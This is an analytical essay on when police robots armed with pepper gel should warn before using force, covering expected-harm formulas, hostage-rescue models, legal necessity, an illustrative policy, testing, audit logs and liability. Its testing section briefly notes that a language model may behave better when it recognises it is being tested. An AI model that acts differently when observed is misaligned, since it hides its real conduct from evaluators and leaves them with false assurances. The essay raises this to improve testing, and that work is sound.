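If it warns first, a real threat may hurt somebody during the interval or because of the warning, and the robot then uses force on anyone who hasn't surrendered. A harmless person escapes the force if the warning exposes the mistake. The expected harm is:

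p[hT + ak + (1 − c)S] + (1 − p)(1 − r)N

Both expressions contain pS + (1 − p)N. Taking that away leaves the rule, which is to warn when:

p(hT + ak) < pcS + (1 − p)rN

The left side is the harm that a warning adds, and the right side is the harm from force that it makes unnecessary.

Here are three cases with a five-second interval (T = 5), one victim if the warning provokes an attack (k = 1), a 60% chance of exposing a mistake (r = 0.6), and force as harmful as a gunshot (S = N = 1).

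| Case | p | h | a | c | Harm added | Harm avoided | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed man, not attacking | 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.044 | 0.52 | Warn |
| Active shooter | 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.06 | Act |
| Captor with a gun to a hostage | 0.95 | 0.002 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.29 | 0.22 | Act |

In the armed man's case, a warning is clearly worth its delay. The robot could wait ten minutes before the added harm outweighed the warning's benefit, even assuming he would shoot somebody every 17 minutes on average, which is very pessimistic for someone who hasn't attacked. Page (2023), in *Defensive Killing by Police*, cites a study of 419 Los Angeles cases in which people tried to get the police to kill them. One officer was injured, and 98% of the cases ended with no force or less-lethal force.

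For the active shooter, the table uses the rate of a very bad attack. At a more typical rate of one victim every 75 seconds, the added harm drops to about 0.12, which is still twice the harm avoided. But if a drone plays the order in flight, T is zero. The added harm is then just under 0.05 and the harm avoided is just under 0.06, so the order is narrowly worth giving.

The captor's case depends almost entirely on the risk of provocation. The five-second delay contributes about 0.01 of the 0.29, so a shorter warning would hardly help. If the provocation risk fell below about 0.22, warning would be the better choice. No negotiator could reliably tell a risk of 0.2 from one of 0.3, so the table doesn't settle what the robot in the bedroom should do.

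The Independent reported that a review of Operation Kratos, the London police's tactics against suicide bombers, identified other crimes in which a firearms officer could shoot to kill without warning. These included cases where someone was holding a weapon to a victim and seemed about to kill them.

The wording alone could change whether a warning to the captor is worth the delay. Law Officer, a police trade publication, argues that adults tend to hear a countdown as controlling, and that the time pressure can prompt them to resist. The argument draws on general findings about stress and decisions. If it holds for captors, a robot that counts down from five would be riskier than one that gives a plain order and waits.

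### Gentler force makes silence easier to justify

Pepper gel usually does far less harm than a bullet. Suppose S and N are both 0.05, so that spraying 20 people counts the same as shooting one innocent person. For the armed man who isn't attacking, the harm a warning adds is still 0.044, but the harm it avoids falls from 0.52 to 0.026. By the formula, it is now better to spray him without warning. This is true whenever S and N are below about 0.085.

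Suppose a robot faces 1,000 such men, 200 of them harmless. If it acts at once, it sprays all 1,000. If it warns first, 400 of the 800 real threats surrender and it recognises 120 of the harmless men as harmless, so it sprays only 480, but 44 more people get shot. The formula counts each spraying as 0.05 of a person shot, so the 520 sprayings avoided are worth 26 people shot. That is fewer than 44, so the formula favours acting without a warning.

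This gives critics of easy less-lethal force reason to worry. A department could follow the formula exactly and end up spraying 1,000 men who hadn't attacked anyone. Each improvement that made the gel safer would strengthen the case for using it without warning. Police could therefore overuse remote weapons, as Jay Stanley fears, even if they calculated carefully.

Supporters of immediate action can fairly object that sparing 520 people sore eyes does not justify 44 people being shot. But 40 of the 44 come from the assumed 5% provocation risk. If that risk is 2%, warning is again the better choice under the formula. The figure for the gel's harm is also a guess, and it leaves out people's fear of a machine that attacks without speaking and any loss of trust in the police who sent it.

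Police might also start sending the robot to reports that are less likely to involve a real threat, because the gel seems mild. Once fewer than half of the people it meets are real threats, the formula favours a warning even when the robot uses gel. A robot programmed on the earlier figures would keep spraying without warning unless somebody noticed that the calls had changed.

### When force fails

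The formula assumes that force will work, but force often fails. Page cites Dallas police records in which 123 of 354 bullets, or 35%, hit their intended target. Five of 19 recent commando rescues of hostages abroad failed, according to PBS. A failed attempt also alerts the suspect to the police, so acting without a warning may provoke the attack it was meant to prevent.

Suppose that one in 20 of the armed men whom the robot sprays fires back. If the robot sprays at once, 40 of the 800 real threats shoot somebody. If it warns first, 44 people get shot during the warning, and about 18 more when the robot sprays the remaining men. The warning now adds 22 victims instead of 44, which is less than the 26 that the avoided sprayings are worth, so warning is again the better choice. That would change if the warning also made the gel much less likely to work.

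The closest published model of a hostage rescue, *Optimal Hostage Rescue Problem Where an Action Can Only Be Taken Once* (Shi, 2003), includes this danger. It has one hostage and a deadline at which police must storm the building. At each step before then, the commander can storm, wait, or try to negotiate, such as by letting the captor hear a relative's voice. The commander can try negotiating only once, and the attempt changes the chances of death and release for one step only. The aim is to maximize the hostage's chance of surviving.

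Shi proves that one of five plans is always best:

- storm at once;
- negotiate, then storm at the next step if the hostage is still captive;
- negotiate, then wait for the deadline;
- wait for the deadline without negotiating;
- wait until the last step before the deadline, negotiate, then storm.

Suppose storming kills the hostage 25% of the time. In each step of waiting, the captor has a 5% chance of killing her and a 2% chance of freeing her. An attempt at negotiation raises the chance of release to 25% for one step. Storming at once gives her a 75% chance of surviving, while negotiating once and then storming gives her 77.5%. If the attempt also angers the captor enough to raise the chance that he kills her in that step above about 8.3%, storming at once is better.

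Shi's model gives no weight to the captor's life and assumes that police know who he is. In the formula above, a warning could never be worthwhile if S and N were zero, but in Shi's model talking first can still be best because storming endangers the hostage. So even someone who cares only about the hostage has a reason to consider a warning whenever force is unreliable.

Planners also have to decide what to minimise. In a companion paper in the *European Journal of Operational Research*, Shi (2003) compares minimising the expected number of deaths with maximising the chance that no hostage dies. Suppose one plan has a 10% chance that all ten hostages die, and another has a 50% chance that exactly one dies. The second plan has fewer expected deaths (0.5 against 1), but the first is more likely to save everyone. *An Optimal Hostage Rescue Problem* (Shi, Ee and Ikuta, 2008) minimises the chance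 that a given number or more die, which would favour the second plan if the number were five. The formula for warnings adds up expected harm, so it gives no extra weight to avoiding a massacre.

All these models need numbers that commanders don't have. Shi writes that someone would have to know the probabilities in advance for each crisis, and that measuring them is very difficult. There is also some evidence against trusting such calculations in the field. Silke (2001), in *When Sums Go Bad*, tested the guidelines from earlier mathematical research against two hijackings and the siege of the Japanese embassy in Peru. The models seem to have failed to predict all three outcomes. Silke thought that averages over many cases could miss what mattered in a particular one, though he expected better models to be possible. Predicting how a siege will end is harder than comparing two choices, but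 a comparison built on bad estimates will also be wrong.

### Watching without speaking

A robot that hasn't been noticed can also watch quietly. This takes time but provokes nobody, and it may still reveal a mistake. If w is the chance that watching reveals a mistake when there is one, watching for T seconds before using force is better than acting at once when phT is smaller than (1 − p)wN. For the captor in the table, with force as harmful as a gunshot, five seconds of watching adds about 0.01 victims, so it's worthwhile if it would reveal at least about one mistake in five. A warning reveals more mistakes, but in this case it adds 30 times as much harm as watching.

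The case for watching is stronger when the only weapon is gel. Suppose the gel fails to stop 40% of captors, and half of those then shoot the hostage. Spraying at once would lead to 0.19 victims on average, the same number as waiting 100 seconds in the captor's case. That case is extreme, because at that rate almost no hostage would survive an hour. The danger per second is far lower in an ordinary siege, so silent watching or negotiation would be better than the gel for much longer.

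In *When Is Information Sufficient for Action?*, Atkinson, Kress and Lange (2016) worked out when searchers should stop watching and strike. They modelled a search for someone hiding in one of several places, with hostage rescue as an example. Tips arrive at random times, and some are wrong. The target also attacks at a random time, but if the searchers strike the wrong place, he realises they are hunting him and attacks immediately.

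With two possible places, the best policy is to strike once the probability of the likelier one reaches a threshold. More reliable tips raise the threshold, because the next tip is worth waiting for. A deadlier or more imminent attack lowers it. With more than two places, a single threshold no longer works.

The result applies to a robot that sees two people and can't tell which is the captor. Suppose each is equally likely to be the captor, striking the wrong person is as bad as an attack, and the camera gives one new clue a second. If each clue is right 90% of the time, the robot should strike immediately only if it expects an attack within 1.25 seconds on average. If each clue is right 60% of the time, that threshold rises to five seconds. A robot with better cameras and software should therefore be more willing to wait, although vendors usually present these improvements as a way to act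 faster.

Game theory helps less with this choice. *Elements of Game Theory* (2015) describes a captor who will be aggressive whatever the police do. The police do best by negotiating while a rescue is more dangerous to the hostages than waiting, and by using force once waiting becomes more dangerous. That matches police doctrine, but the conclusion follows from swapping two payoffs in a table, and a commander's difficulty is knowing when waiting has become the more dangerous option. The game also treats warning, negotiating and silent watching as the same passive move.

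In "A Sheriff's Dilemma", a teaching example from Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham's *Analyzing Bayesian Games*, a sheriff faces an armed suspect who may or may not be a criminal. The sheriff would rather shoot only if the suspect shoots, but both must decide at the same moment, so the sheriff can't give a warning first. A robot that can risk being shot at doesn't have to decide at the same moment as the suspect, so it can warn first.

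### Boats and checkpoints

Armed forces face a similar choice when a boat or car approaches them, and researchers have studied warnings more directly in that setting. In *Effectiveness of Non-Lethal Capabilities in a Maritime Environment*, Sickinger (2006) simulated a US Navy ship entering port at Norfolk, Virginia, among hostile, neutral and loitering boats. The ship could hail them over a loudspeaker, dazzle them with light or fire warning munitions before using lethal force.

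Across more than 750,000 data points, warnings were extremely effective at separating threats from harmless boats. The first warning mattered most for turning away crews who weren't suicidal, but warnings failed against boats that loitered nearby and then attacked at close range. Sickinger had to choose ranges of values for the crews' fear and aggression, so the warnings' success partly reflects her assumptions. The failure at close range is easier to believe, because there is little time to do anything when an attacker is already close, as a hostage-taker always is to his hostage.

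In *Tactical Checkpoint* (2010), Mezzacappa, Sheridan and colleagues tested warnings on 30 drivers for the US Army. When the researchers briefly shone a coloured light or a green laser at the drivers without explanation, nobody stopped, and most drove on as usual. When the researchers added signs or spoken instructions such as "Stop!", more drivers obeyed the spoken instruction the second time they heard it. The colour or type of light made no significant difference.

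These drivers weren't hostile, so the experiment is evidence about r, the chance that a warning exposes a mistake. If people don't understand a signal, r is near zero. DSIAC's *Developing Non-Lethal Weapons*, from a US defence information centre, reports that dazzling lasers helped soldiers tell combatants from civilians and reduced shootings at checkpoints. Both findings can be true if the drivers at real checkpoints had learned what the light meant.

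In the armed man's case, repeating an order takes five more seconds and adds 0.004 victims on average. If force is as harmful as a gunshot, the repetition is worthwhile when it raises r by more than two percentage points. Against an active shooter, the same delay would add about half a victim, which no improvement in r could justify.

### Suspects who learn the rule

A formula with fixed inputs doesn't account for suspects changing their behaviour in response to it. A captor who knows that the robot always waits five seconds can safely use that time to move the hostage or shoot. If the robot acts without warning only when the gun touches her head, he can hold it a few inches away and be just as dangerous.

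If police robots never give a warning before attacking, captors may learn to treat the sight of one as the start of an attack. The robot's arrival would then risk provoking them, and omitting the warning would no longer avoid that risk.

*Elements of Game Theory* points out that a threat works better when the player has a record of carrying it out. The same is true of promises, and an order to surrender implies a promise that the robot won't use force on a man who obeys. If a robot sprayed people who were putting their guns down, the next man would be less likely to surrender. He would also be less likely to surrender if a robot kept repeating "or we will use force" and did nothing. The chance of surrender, c, therefore depends partly on how police have used their machines before.

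One defence is to be unpredictable. McClurg and Wagner cite work on patrolling robots that choose their routes partly at random, so that an intruder who has studied them can't predict where they will be. A police robot could always give the minimum time to comply and then add a random few seconds. A captor couldn't time his move to the end of the interval, and everyone would still have the chance to surrender. Choosing at random whether to warn somebody would be hard to justify, since two people who behaved identically would get different treatment.

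### Necessity against the sum

The legal test for police force under the UN principles is whether gentler means would work, not which choice leads to the least total harm. The formula can therefore favour force even when gentler means would work. With gel, it favoured spraying an armed man who wasn't attacking anyone, although an order might well have been enough.

The conflict is worse with deadly force. Police in London shot Jean Charles de Menezes seven times in the head on 22 July 2005 after mistaking him for a suicide bomber. The Independent reported that under Kratos, officers didn't need to shout a warning or identify themselves if they judged that they had strong enough intelligence that a suspect intended mass murder. After the bombings of 7 July, the police identified 250 incidents in which officers thought they might be dealing with a suicide bomber.

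Suppose, very generously, that 6% of such suspects were real bombers, each of whom would kill 20 people. Letting a suspect go would lead to 1.2 deaths on average, and shooting him would lead to one. If nine in ten bombers would detonate when challenged, a warning would add 1.08 deaths and avoid only 0.56. By this count, shooting every suspect without warning would do the least harm, although 94 of every 100 people shot would be innocent. The Metropolitan Police's own account, *Operation Kratos*, denies that Kratos was a shoot-to-kill policy and describes a range of tactics that began with an unarmed officer stopping someone.

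The best argument for legal necessity is that those 94 people have done nothing to lose their protection. Page explains that philosophers call a person "liable" to defensive force if using it doesn't wrong them, usually because they are responsible for a threat. Force against someone who isn't liable can be justified only if it prevents a much greater evil. Killing 94 innocent people to prevent 120 deaths hardly meets that test. A formula that gives S and N the same value leaves out liability.

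Defenders of adding up harm can reply that judgments of necessity depend on the same probabilities, even when nobody states them. Nobody can decide whether a warning would "create a risk of death" without some estimate of h and a. Page describes the philosopher Seth Lazar's argument against a fixed threshold, such as requiring 90% certainty that someone is liable before killing him. Lazar thinks a lower probability may be enough if many people could die because of waiting. His argument is persuasive for a gunman in a crowded bank, and a legal rule that left out the number of people in danger would be bad.

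Page accepts part of each argument. She would let police shoot on an uncertain sign, such as a hand moving towards a waistband, when they know a violent crime is in progress. It is fair for a robber who has just shot a bank teller to bear more of the risk than his victims do. She finds the case for such a policy extremely weak when the person has done nothing violent. Police must know about the violence, not just suspect it, so a robot could not rely on an unconfirmed alert from its own software.

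She also argues that a government must justify the trade-off with evidence, and that American governments haven't tried to. The existing figures aren't reassuring. In 21% of the Los Angeles County sheriff's shootings from 2005 to 2010, deputies thought they saw someone holding or reaching for a gun but hadn't confirmed it. In 61% of those cases, the person immediately proved to be unarmed. Page notes that this overstates the error rate, because when deputies do find a gun, they usually report the incident as an ordinary shooting of an armed suspect.

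Most of the conflict disappears if the law determines whether a robot may use force at all, and the calculation is used only to determine whether it should speak first. The robot then gives the man who isn't attacking an order, however mild the gel is, and it doesn't shoot a suspect who is 94% likely to be innocent. It still uses immediate force against the active shooter. The calculation does matter for the captor with a gun to the hostage's head, because the law permits force against him, but the result depends on the risk that a warning would provoke him, which nobody has measured.

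## How the rule is written, tested and audited

An officer can follow an instruction to warn "where feasible" even if nobody has defined the phrase. A programmer has to replace it with conditions a machine can check, such as how many seconds have passed since the loudspeaker stopped and whether anyone is within the suspect's reach. Whoever writes those conditions then makes part of the judgement the officer would have made, and the system that interprets the camera picture makes the rest.

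### What "feasible" would mean in code

The San Francisco Police Department's *DGO5.01 "Use of Force Policy and Proper Control of a Person"* defines an action as feasible if officers can carry it out and still achieve their lawful objective "without increasing risk to the officer or another person". Software could check part of this, such as whether every officer is behind cover, in which case a warning adds little or nothing to their risk. The added risk to a hostage depends on how the captor will react, which no sensor measures, so a person has to judge that risk and the software can only record the judgement.

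The same order treats a threat as imminent only if the person has the present ability, opportunity and apparent intent to cause death or serious injury immediately. Software can estimate ability from the pistol and opportunity from the distance to the woman, but intent is much harder to estimate. A programmer could replace it with "gun within one metre of another person", which is easy to check but would wrongly attribute that intent to an armed parent shielding a child.

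Under the order, officers must announce pepper spray before using it, if feasible, and give the person a reasonable chance to comply, unless that would endanger somebody or let the person "undermine the deployment". Anyone who hears the warning can cover their eyes, so a program that applied this last exception literally would never have to wait for the person to comply.

The order also seems inconsistent about whether officers may use chemical agents on the man in the bedroom. It describes them as a way to deal with unarmed attackers and people armed with something other than a firearm, which leaves him out. But its chart of force options lets officers use any available weapon against someone whose actions are likely to kill. A programmer has to resolve this in advance rather than on the spot, as an officer can. *Policy Central* (2026) describes software, piloted with a police department,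 that searches the department's policies for passages that may conflict or repeat each other. The department's policy and legal staff then decide whether two passages really conflict.

The term "deadly force" causes similar trouble. The *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022) classed an explosive charge delivered by robot as intermediate force, or as the most serious type if it badly injured or killed someone. A machine can't use that classification to decide whether to act, because it depends on the outcome. The force order's definition works better because it covers any force that creates a substantial risk of death or serious injury. That definition now matters because the San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy* forbids using robots "as a deadly force option" but doesn't rule out lesser force.

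The police version that the city approved and then dropped would have been even harder to program. It required risks to life to "outweigh any other force option", as quoted in Government Technology's *San Francisco PD Releases Draft of Robot Deadly Force Policy*. A risk can't outweigh an option, so a programmer would have had to guess what to compare. Supervisor Peskin's rejected line would have avoided this problem because it banned all robotic force.

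A rule also has to define force. In 2024, police in Lubbock, Texas, used a robot to spray tear gas into a room where a suspect had barricaded himself. When he ran out, the operators pinned him down by driving the robot on top of him, according to Governing's *The Rising Call for Regulating Police Robots*. A rule that covered only the robot's weapon would have allowed that. The Policing Project would bar police robots from intentionally touching people or blocking their way, except in a rescue or to keep them away from a hazard. That would also stop a robot from getting in front of a school shooter, as the robots in the Columbine simulation did, unless a gunman counts as a hazard.

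Once people have settled the terms, the rule itself is short. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) illustrates a language for writing permissions and obligations, using a self-driving car that must stop if pedestrians are crossing. In simplified form, three lines for a police robot might read:

- normally obliged(warn(P)) if threat(P)
- not permitted(spray(P)) if surrendering(P)
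- not permitted(spray(P)) if not warned(P) and not exempt(P)

P stands for a person. "Normally" marks a default that other rules can override, which is roughly what "where feasible" does in prose. Almost all the difficulty is in deciding when someone counts as a threat, is surrendering or is exempt from a warning, because those facts come from cameras and people.

Language models can draft such rules from a written policy, but *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) cautions that vague or context-dependent wording may produce incomplete or incorrect rules. A rule about warnings also depends on timing and probability, and the paper notes that a compact rule language may not capture either.

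### An example policy

The example policy below is for a robot with a loudspeaker, a lit sign, a screen and pepper gel. It isn't any department's actual policy, and it assumes the law lets police use force through robots, which the Policing Project's moratorium would forbid.

1. The robot may use gel only to stop an imminent threat of death or serious injury to another person. Damage to the robot never justifies it.
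2. Before using gel, the robot lights its "POLICE" sign and plays this order: "Police. Put everything down and keep your hands open, or we will use pepper gel." The screen shows the same words in English and the area's second language. Officers stay silent.
3. After the order ends, the robot waits at least five seconds. It keeps waiting if the person has started to obey. The wait ends early only if he starts to attack someone.
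4. If he can't reach or shoot anyone else, the robot doesn't use gel. It repeats the order and connects him to a negotiator, who gives their name.
5. The robot may act without waiting if he is already shooting or attacking people, but it still plays the order on its way. It may stay silent only if the commander decides that a warning would put a hostage in greater danger, and records why.
6. A trained commander who can see the live picture must approve the gel. The commander may approve it up to two minutes ahead, against one person and for one described movement. That permission ends if the camera loses him, the weapon changes hands or an officer enters.
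7. The robot stops when he drops the weapon, shows empty hands or can no longer attack, or when anyone on the team orders it to stop. A stop order locks the nozzle until the commander has read who gave it and why.
8. If a sensor fails, or the commander and the software disagree about who is dangerous, the robot doesn't use gel. It keeps sending pictures and sound if it can, and alerts the officers outside so that they can decide whether to go in.

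The order has 15 words and takes six seconds to say at an ordinary pace, so with the five-second wait, the warning lasts at least 11 seconds. A boy holding a snack bag could obey the order. The five-second wait is a guess, because nobody has measured how long a frightened person needs to put down a gun. A department should lengthen it if tests show that people need more time.

Step 5 leaves the decision about a captor holding a hostage to the commander because the calculation of expected harm gave no firm answer in that case. Step 8 favours the person the robot might spray by mistake over the hostage it might save. A city could reverse that priority when officers have already identified the gunman, but it should do so in the published policy, not in a software setting.

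Isaacs and colleagues propose keeping the weapon locked until a supervisor has approved the force and certified that it meets the guidelines. They add that lawmakers might allow robotic force only where it replaces deadly force with something less lethal. The first idea fits step 6, but the hostage may not have time for certification during a countdown, so the supervisor would have to certify the advance permission.

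Step 4 uses a negotiator because the Policing Project's *Accountability* would allow only human operators who identify themselves and their agency to hold two-way conversations through a robot. General announcements are exempt, and a recorded order might count as one, but a person should take over once the man answers.

### Earlier attempts to encode force

Ronald Arkin and colleagues at Georgia Tech designed the best-known early system, the "ethical governor", for autonomous weapons. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) notes that researchers generally credit them with the first implementation of ethical reasoning in a machine. Their governor, published in 2009, was a separate module that checked plans to use lethal force before the weapon could carry them out. It blocked any plan that violated the laws of war, the rules of engagement or proportionality.

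Keeping the rules in a separate module makes them easier to inspect. A police department may be unable to work out why a neural network classified an object as a gun, but it can read eight rules and check what happens when each one applies. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) proposes the same separation for robots in general, keeping explicit rules written by specialists outside the software that chooses the robot's actions.

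According to *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), no known governor could work out whether a response was proportionate. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) objects that something must classify the situation before any coded rule applies. The laws of war protect soldiers who have laid down their arms from attack, but not civilians who join the fighting, so a governor that confuses the two will apply the wrong rule even if every rule is coded correctly. A police governor would make the same error if it mistook a hostage who had seized her captor's pistol for the captor.

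*Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* (Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson, 2023) examines the separate question of when a person may lawfully use force against a robot. American self-defence law generally requires a reasonable belief, even if mistaken, that physical harm is imminent, and a proportionate response. Because a robot is property, even a fairly small threat may justify destroying it.

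In one example from Zhu and colleagues, a robot quietly follows a tired person home at night at what its software treats as a polite distance, then speeds up to pass. The person could reasonably feel stalked and hit the robot, even though the robot also behaved reasonably. Zhu and colleagues recommend that companies publicly promise to value people's safety above their robots'. They also recommend that researchers look for robot behaviour that people reliably understand and study how attitudes differ between groups, and that standards cover strangers who have never used a robot. They leave robots that protect people to future work, so the paper offers no rules for a robot's own use of force.

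It does support the second sentence of step 1. A householder who smashes a small robot in his hallway may believe he is defending himself, and he would be punished for it if software classed this as an attack on police.

### Testing for wrongful force and harmful delay

A test has to measure both wrongful force and harmful delay, because a robot could avoid the first by never spraying anyone and the second by spraying everyone immediately. Wrongful force is the share of runs in which the robot uses gel on someone whom the policy protects. Harmful delay is the time between when force became justified and when it took effect, together with the number of people hurt in between. A panel watching the complete recording can determine when force became justified, preferably before learning what the robot did.

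The scenarios need to include people who make the rule hard to apply. No standard set for police robots is publicly known, but one for the example policy might start with these:

| Scenario | Correct response | Main measure |
|---|---|---|
| Captor puts the gun to a hostage's head after the commander has approved gel for that movement | Use gel | Delay before the gel reaches him |
| Boy carries a toy rifle and threatens nobody | Give the order, no gel | Wrongful force |
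| Man lowers his pistol halfway through the order | Lock the nozzle | Gel used after he starts to lower it |
| Man with a gun can't hear, and is alone | Show the sign and screen, no gel | Whether his silence led to force |
| Hostage seizes the pistol | Cancel the permission | Gel used on the hostage |
| Gunman is shooting people in a corridor | Give the order while moving, then act as soon as the commander approves | People shot after the robot arrives |
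| Camera picture freezes | No gel, alert officers | Time taken to notice the fault |

Designers should run most of these scenarios in pairs that differ by one detail, as Taylor did with the gun and the phone. A man raising a pistol and a man laying it on the floor are a particularly useful pair. If the robot can't tell them apart, a good average score on the other scenarios shouldn't reassure anyone.

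Hearing people may also miss the order. Zhu and colleagues point out that construction noise can drown out speech and that visual signals may fail at night or for people with poor sight. Testers can use headphones, darkness, recorded noise and volunteers who speak other languages.

A frozen picture is more dangerous than a blank one because a man in it appears to be standing still even if he has moved. Testers should also cover the lens, delay the sound, fill the room with smoke and cut the radio link during the order. They should include ordinary accidents too. Governing reports that in 2011 a San Francisco police robot dropped some old grenades and ran over them, though none exploded.

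Simulation can provide many runs, but it can't show whether police will use the robot properly. That requires live exercises with actors, real commanders and officers, and harmless dye in place of gel. The commander shouldn't know whether the next room contains a gunman, a boy with a toy or a plain-clothes officer. Some runs should use police without a robot, so that testers can compare the robot's mistakes with those officers make on their own.

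McClurg and Wagner provide a partial model for testing warnings. They registered their hypotheses before the experiment, calculated how many people they needed and included a group that faced no robot. But their volunteers were told to keep shooting, and a test of warnings would have to let people surrender. Testers could make surrender a real choice by paying volunteers more for escaping and taking money away if the robot sprays them, though the stakes would be far lower than in an actual siege. They would also need to look after the volunteers, since a live hostage exercise could be more upsetting than the virtual-reality study, in which seven of 172 participants stopped because of emotional discomfort.

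A robot must complete many test runs without a mistake before its record is good evidence of a low error rate. If it makes no mistakes in n independent runs, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 300 such runs, testers can conclude only that the robot sprays the wrong person in fewer than about 1 in 100 scenes. To show a rate below 1 in 1,000, they need about 3,000 runs without a mistake. Either result applies only to scenes like those in the test.

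If a language model makes the choice, its test results may also overstate how well it would perform in a real emergency, because a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* recommends staged deployment, in which operators relax restrictions as their confidence grows. A police robot could begin by only giving warnings while its software secretly recorded when it would have proposed gel. Reviewers could then compare those proposals with what people decided. This would be slow. San Francisco's police used their small throwable robots seven times in 2025, and at that rate collecting 3,000 cases would take more than 400 years.

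### What a proof can show

Engineers can sometimes prove that software obeys a rule, which is stronger evidence than repeated testing. In model checking, a program checks every state that a model of the system can reach to see whether any breaks the rule. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* describes how model checking was used to provide guarantees about how an autonomous aircraft would make and carry out plans involving ethical decisions. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) applied formal verification to an "ethical consequence engine", but noted that little such work had dealt directly with practical autonomous systems.

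For the example policy, a proof could establish that the robot never releases gel after a stop order or while the software has the man marked as surrendering. It could also reveal a sequence nobody had thought of, such as a permission expiring at the same instant the man moves. A proof is useful here because tests might never produce that timing.

But the proof assumes that the software describes the room correctly. Suppose the camera software reports that a student dressed as a soldier is aiming a rifle at a classmate, when he is holding a clarinet. A robot with verified code could spray him while meeting every condition in the policy. A proof also can't show that the rule is a good one. If the rule requires a two-second wait, a robot that follows it flawlessly will still act too soon for someone who needs three.

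### Logs, near misses and outside audits

After an incident, investigators need to know what the robot sensed, what it said, who approved the force and what it then did. A log of the bedroom incident might contain these entries:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 21:14:02.0 | Software detects a pistol in the man's right hand |
| 21:14:05.0 | Loudspeaker starts the order |
| 21:14:09.0 | Commander approves gel if he points the pistol at the woman |
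| 21:14:11.0 | Order ends |
| 21:14:13.2 | Software reports the pistol pointing at the woman |
| 21:14:13.4 | Nozzle releases gel |

The robot waited only 2.4 seconds after the order, which the policy allows if the man starts to attack. Everything went correctly according to the log alone, but the video might show that he was lowering the pistol to the floor and that the barrel swept past the woman on its way down. The log therefore has to keep the original video and sound alongside the software's reports. It should also record what the commander's screen showed at the moment of approval, because a delayed link could have shown a scene that had already changed.

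Reviewers should examine every use of gel and every skipped warning, including those that ended well. They should also examine near misses, such as a stop order given when the robot was about to spray, and cases in which someone was hurt while the robot waited. Reviewers who looked only at people the robot sprayed would find wrongful force but miss harmful delay. San Francisco's force order already requires reviewers to consider whether an officer had an opportunity to warn and took it, so asking this about a robot would not be new.

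The Policing Project wants robots to record operators' commands automatically and outside officials, such as state attorneys general or inspectors general, to carry out routine audits. It would also require independent safety testing and make vendors supply data to support their marketing claims. Isaacs and colleagues add that every use of robotic force should get an independent public review. Outside review matters because a department that investigates its own robot has an interest in finding no fault with the robot or the officers who approved it.

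San Francisco shows how much public reporting can leave out. The San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy 2025 Annual Report* (2026) states that the throwable robots helped to locate suspects, that nobody was hurt and that internal audits found no violations. It doesn't describe the seven incidents individually or record what, if anything, officers said through the robots. The 2025 report's section on submachine guns states that police didn't use them in 2024, which suggests that someone copied the previous year's text. The first annual report was about six months late, according to *San Francisco Police Break State Law, Illegally Acquire Surveillance Drones*, a page by AFSC, a Quaker campaign group that has sued the department over public records.

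### Equipment law and product law

San Francisco publishes that report because California requires it. *Government Code Section 7070* and the sections after it require local police to get their elected overseers' approval for "military equipment", which includes remotely piloted ground and air vehicles and weaponised vehicles of any kind. Police must publish their proposed policy at least 30 days before a public hearing, and the overseers may approve it only if they find that no reasonable alternative would keep officers and civilians equally safe. Each year the police must report on uses, complaints and violations and hold a public meeting. If the overseers find that the equipment hasn't met the standards, they must change the policy or refuse to renew it.

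The law isn't well suited to changes in software. The California Department of Justice's *Guidance for Preparing Assembly Bill 481 "Military Equipment" Use Policies* (2024) explains that a "type" of equipment means everything with the same manufacturer's model number. An update could turn a remote-controlled robot into a supervised one without changing that number. Police would probably still need new approval, because the law also requires it before they use existing equipment in a way their governing body hasn't approved. But a department might not recognise that an update changes how the robot is used. A city could remove the doubt by naming the permitted form of control in its policy. The guidance also says that state agencies, unlike local police, don't need a governing body's approval or an annual report.

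European product law may not fully cover armed police robots. The EU's 2006 machinery directive excludes machines specially designed for military or police purposes, and the regulation that replaces it in January 2027 keeps that exclusion. If police buy and adapt a general-purpose robot, the law still covers the robot as its maker sold it.

The EU AI Act applies to ordinary policing but exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Its stricter requirements, including automatic logs and human oversight, apply to "high-risk" systems. Its list of high-risk police uses includes lie detectors and some software that assesses the risk of offending, but it does not include deciding whether to use force. AI can also count as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that other EU law regulates, but the EU's machinery rules exclude machines built specifically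 for police use.

An armed robot might still qualify because the list covers systems that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data. That would probably include software that judged from a man's face and voice whether he was about to shoot, but not software that only detected a gun in his hand. The simpler software could therefore face fewer duties even though it doesn't assess whether he intends to shoot. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* suggests deriving robots' rules from the AI Act or from safety standards for industrial and personal-care robots. For police use of force, that would help with requirements such as logging and emergency stops, but those standards are meant to keep robots from hurting people and don't define when hurting someone is justified.

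### Who answers for an error

Under the example policy, the commander should answer for approving gel when the live video didn't justify it. The operator should answer for ignoring a surrender that was clearly visible on the screen, if there was time to stop the robot. The agency should answer for the rule itself, for poor training and for sending the robot on calls it was never tested for. The maker should answer if the nozzle fires without a command, the stop order fails or the software performs worse than the company promised. More than one of them can be at fault for the same injury.

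American law divides responsibility less neatly. Qualified immunity would often protect the commander and the operator. Isaacs and colleagues cite a man who couldn't recover damages after a police dog bit him as he sat with his arms raised, because the precedent concerned someone lying down. Every new sensor or weapon on a robot would give officers another difference from past cases to cite. Cities can't claim that immunity, but an injured person must usually show that the city's own policy or custom caused the violation. That might be easier to prove with a rule written into the robot's software than with an officer's split-second choice.

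Isaacs and colleagues expect some lawsuits to target the makers instead, alleging that they designed the robot without allowing for foreseeable dangers. A maker could reply that the police chose the settings, and the police could reply that nobody can fully predict how a trained system will behave. The paper proposes a way to compensate victims outside the courts, so that they don't go unpaid while the maker and the police blame each other. The Policing Project would let injured people sue over violations of the rules on robots, or give an independent body the power to compensate them.

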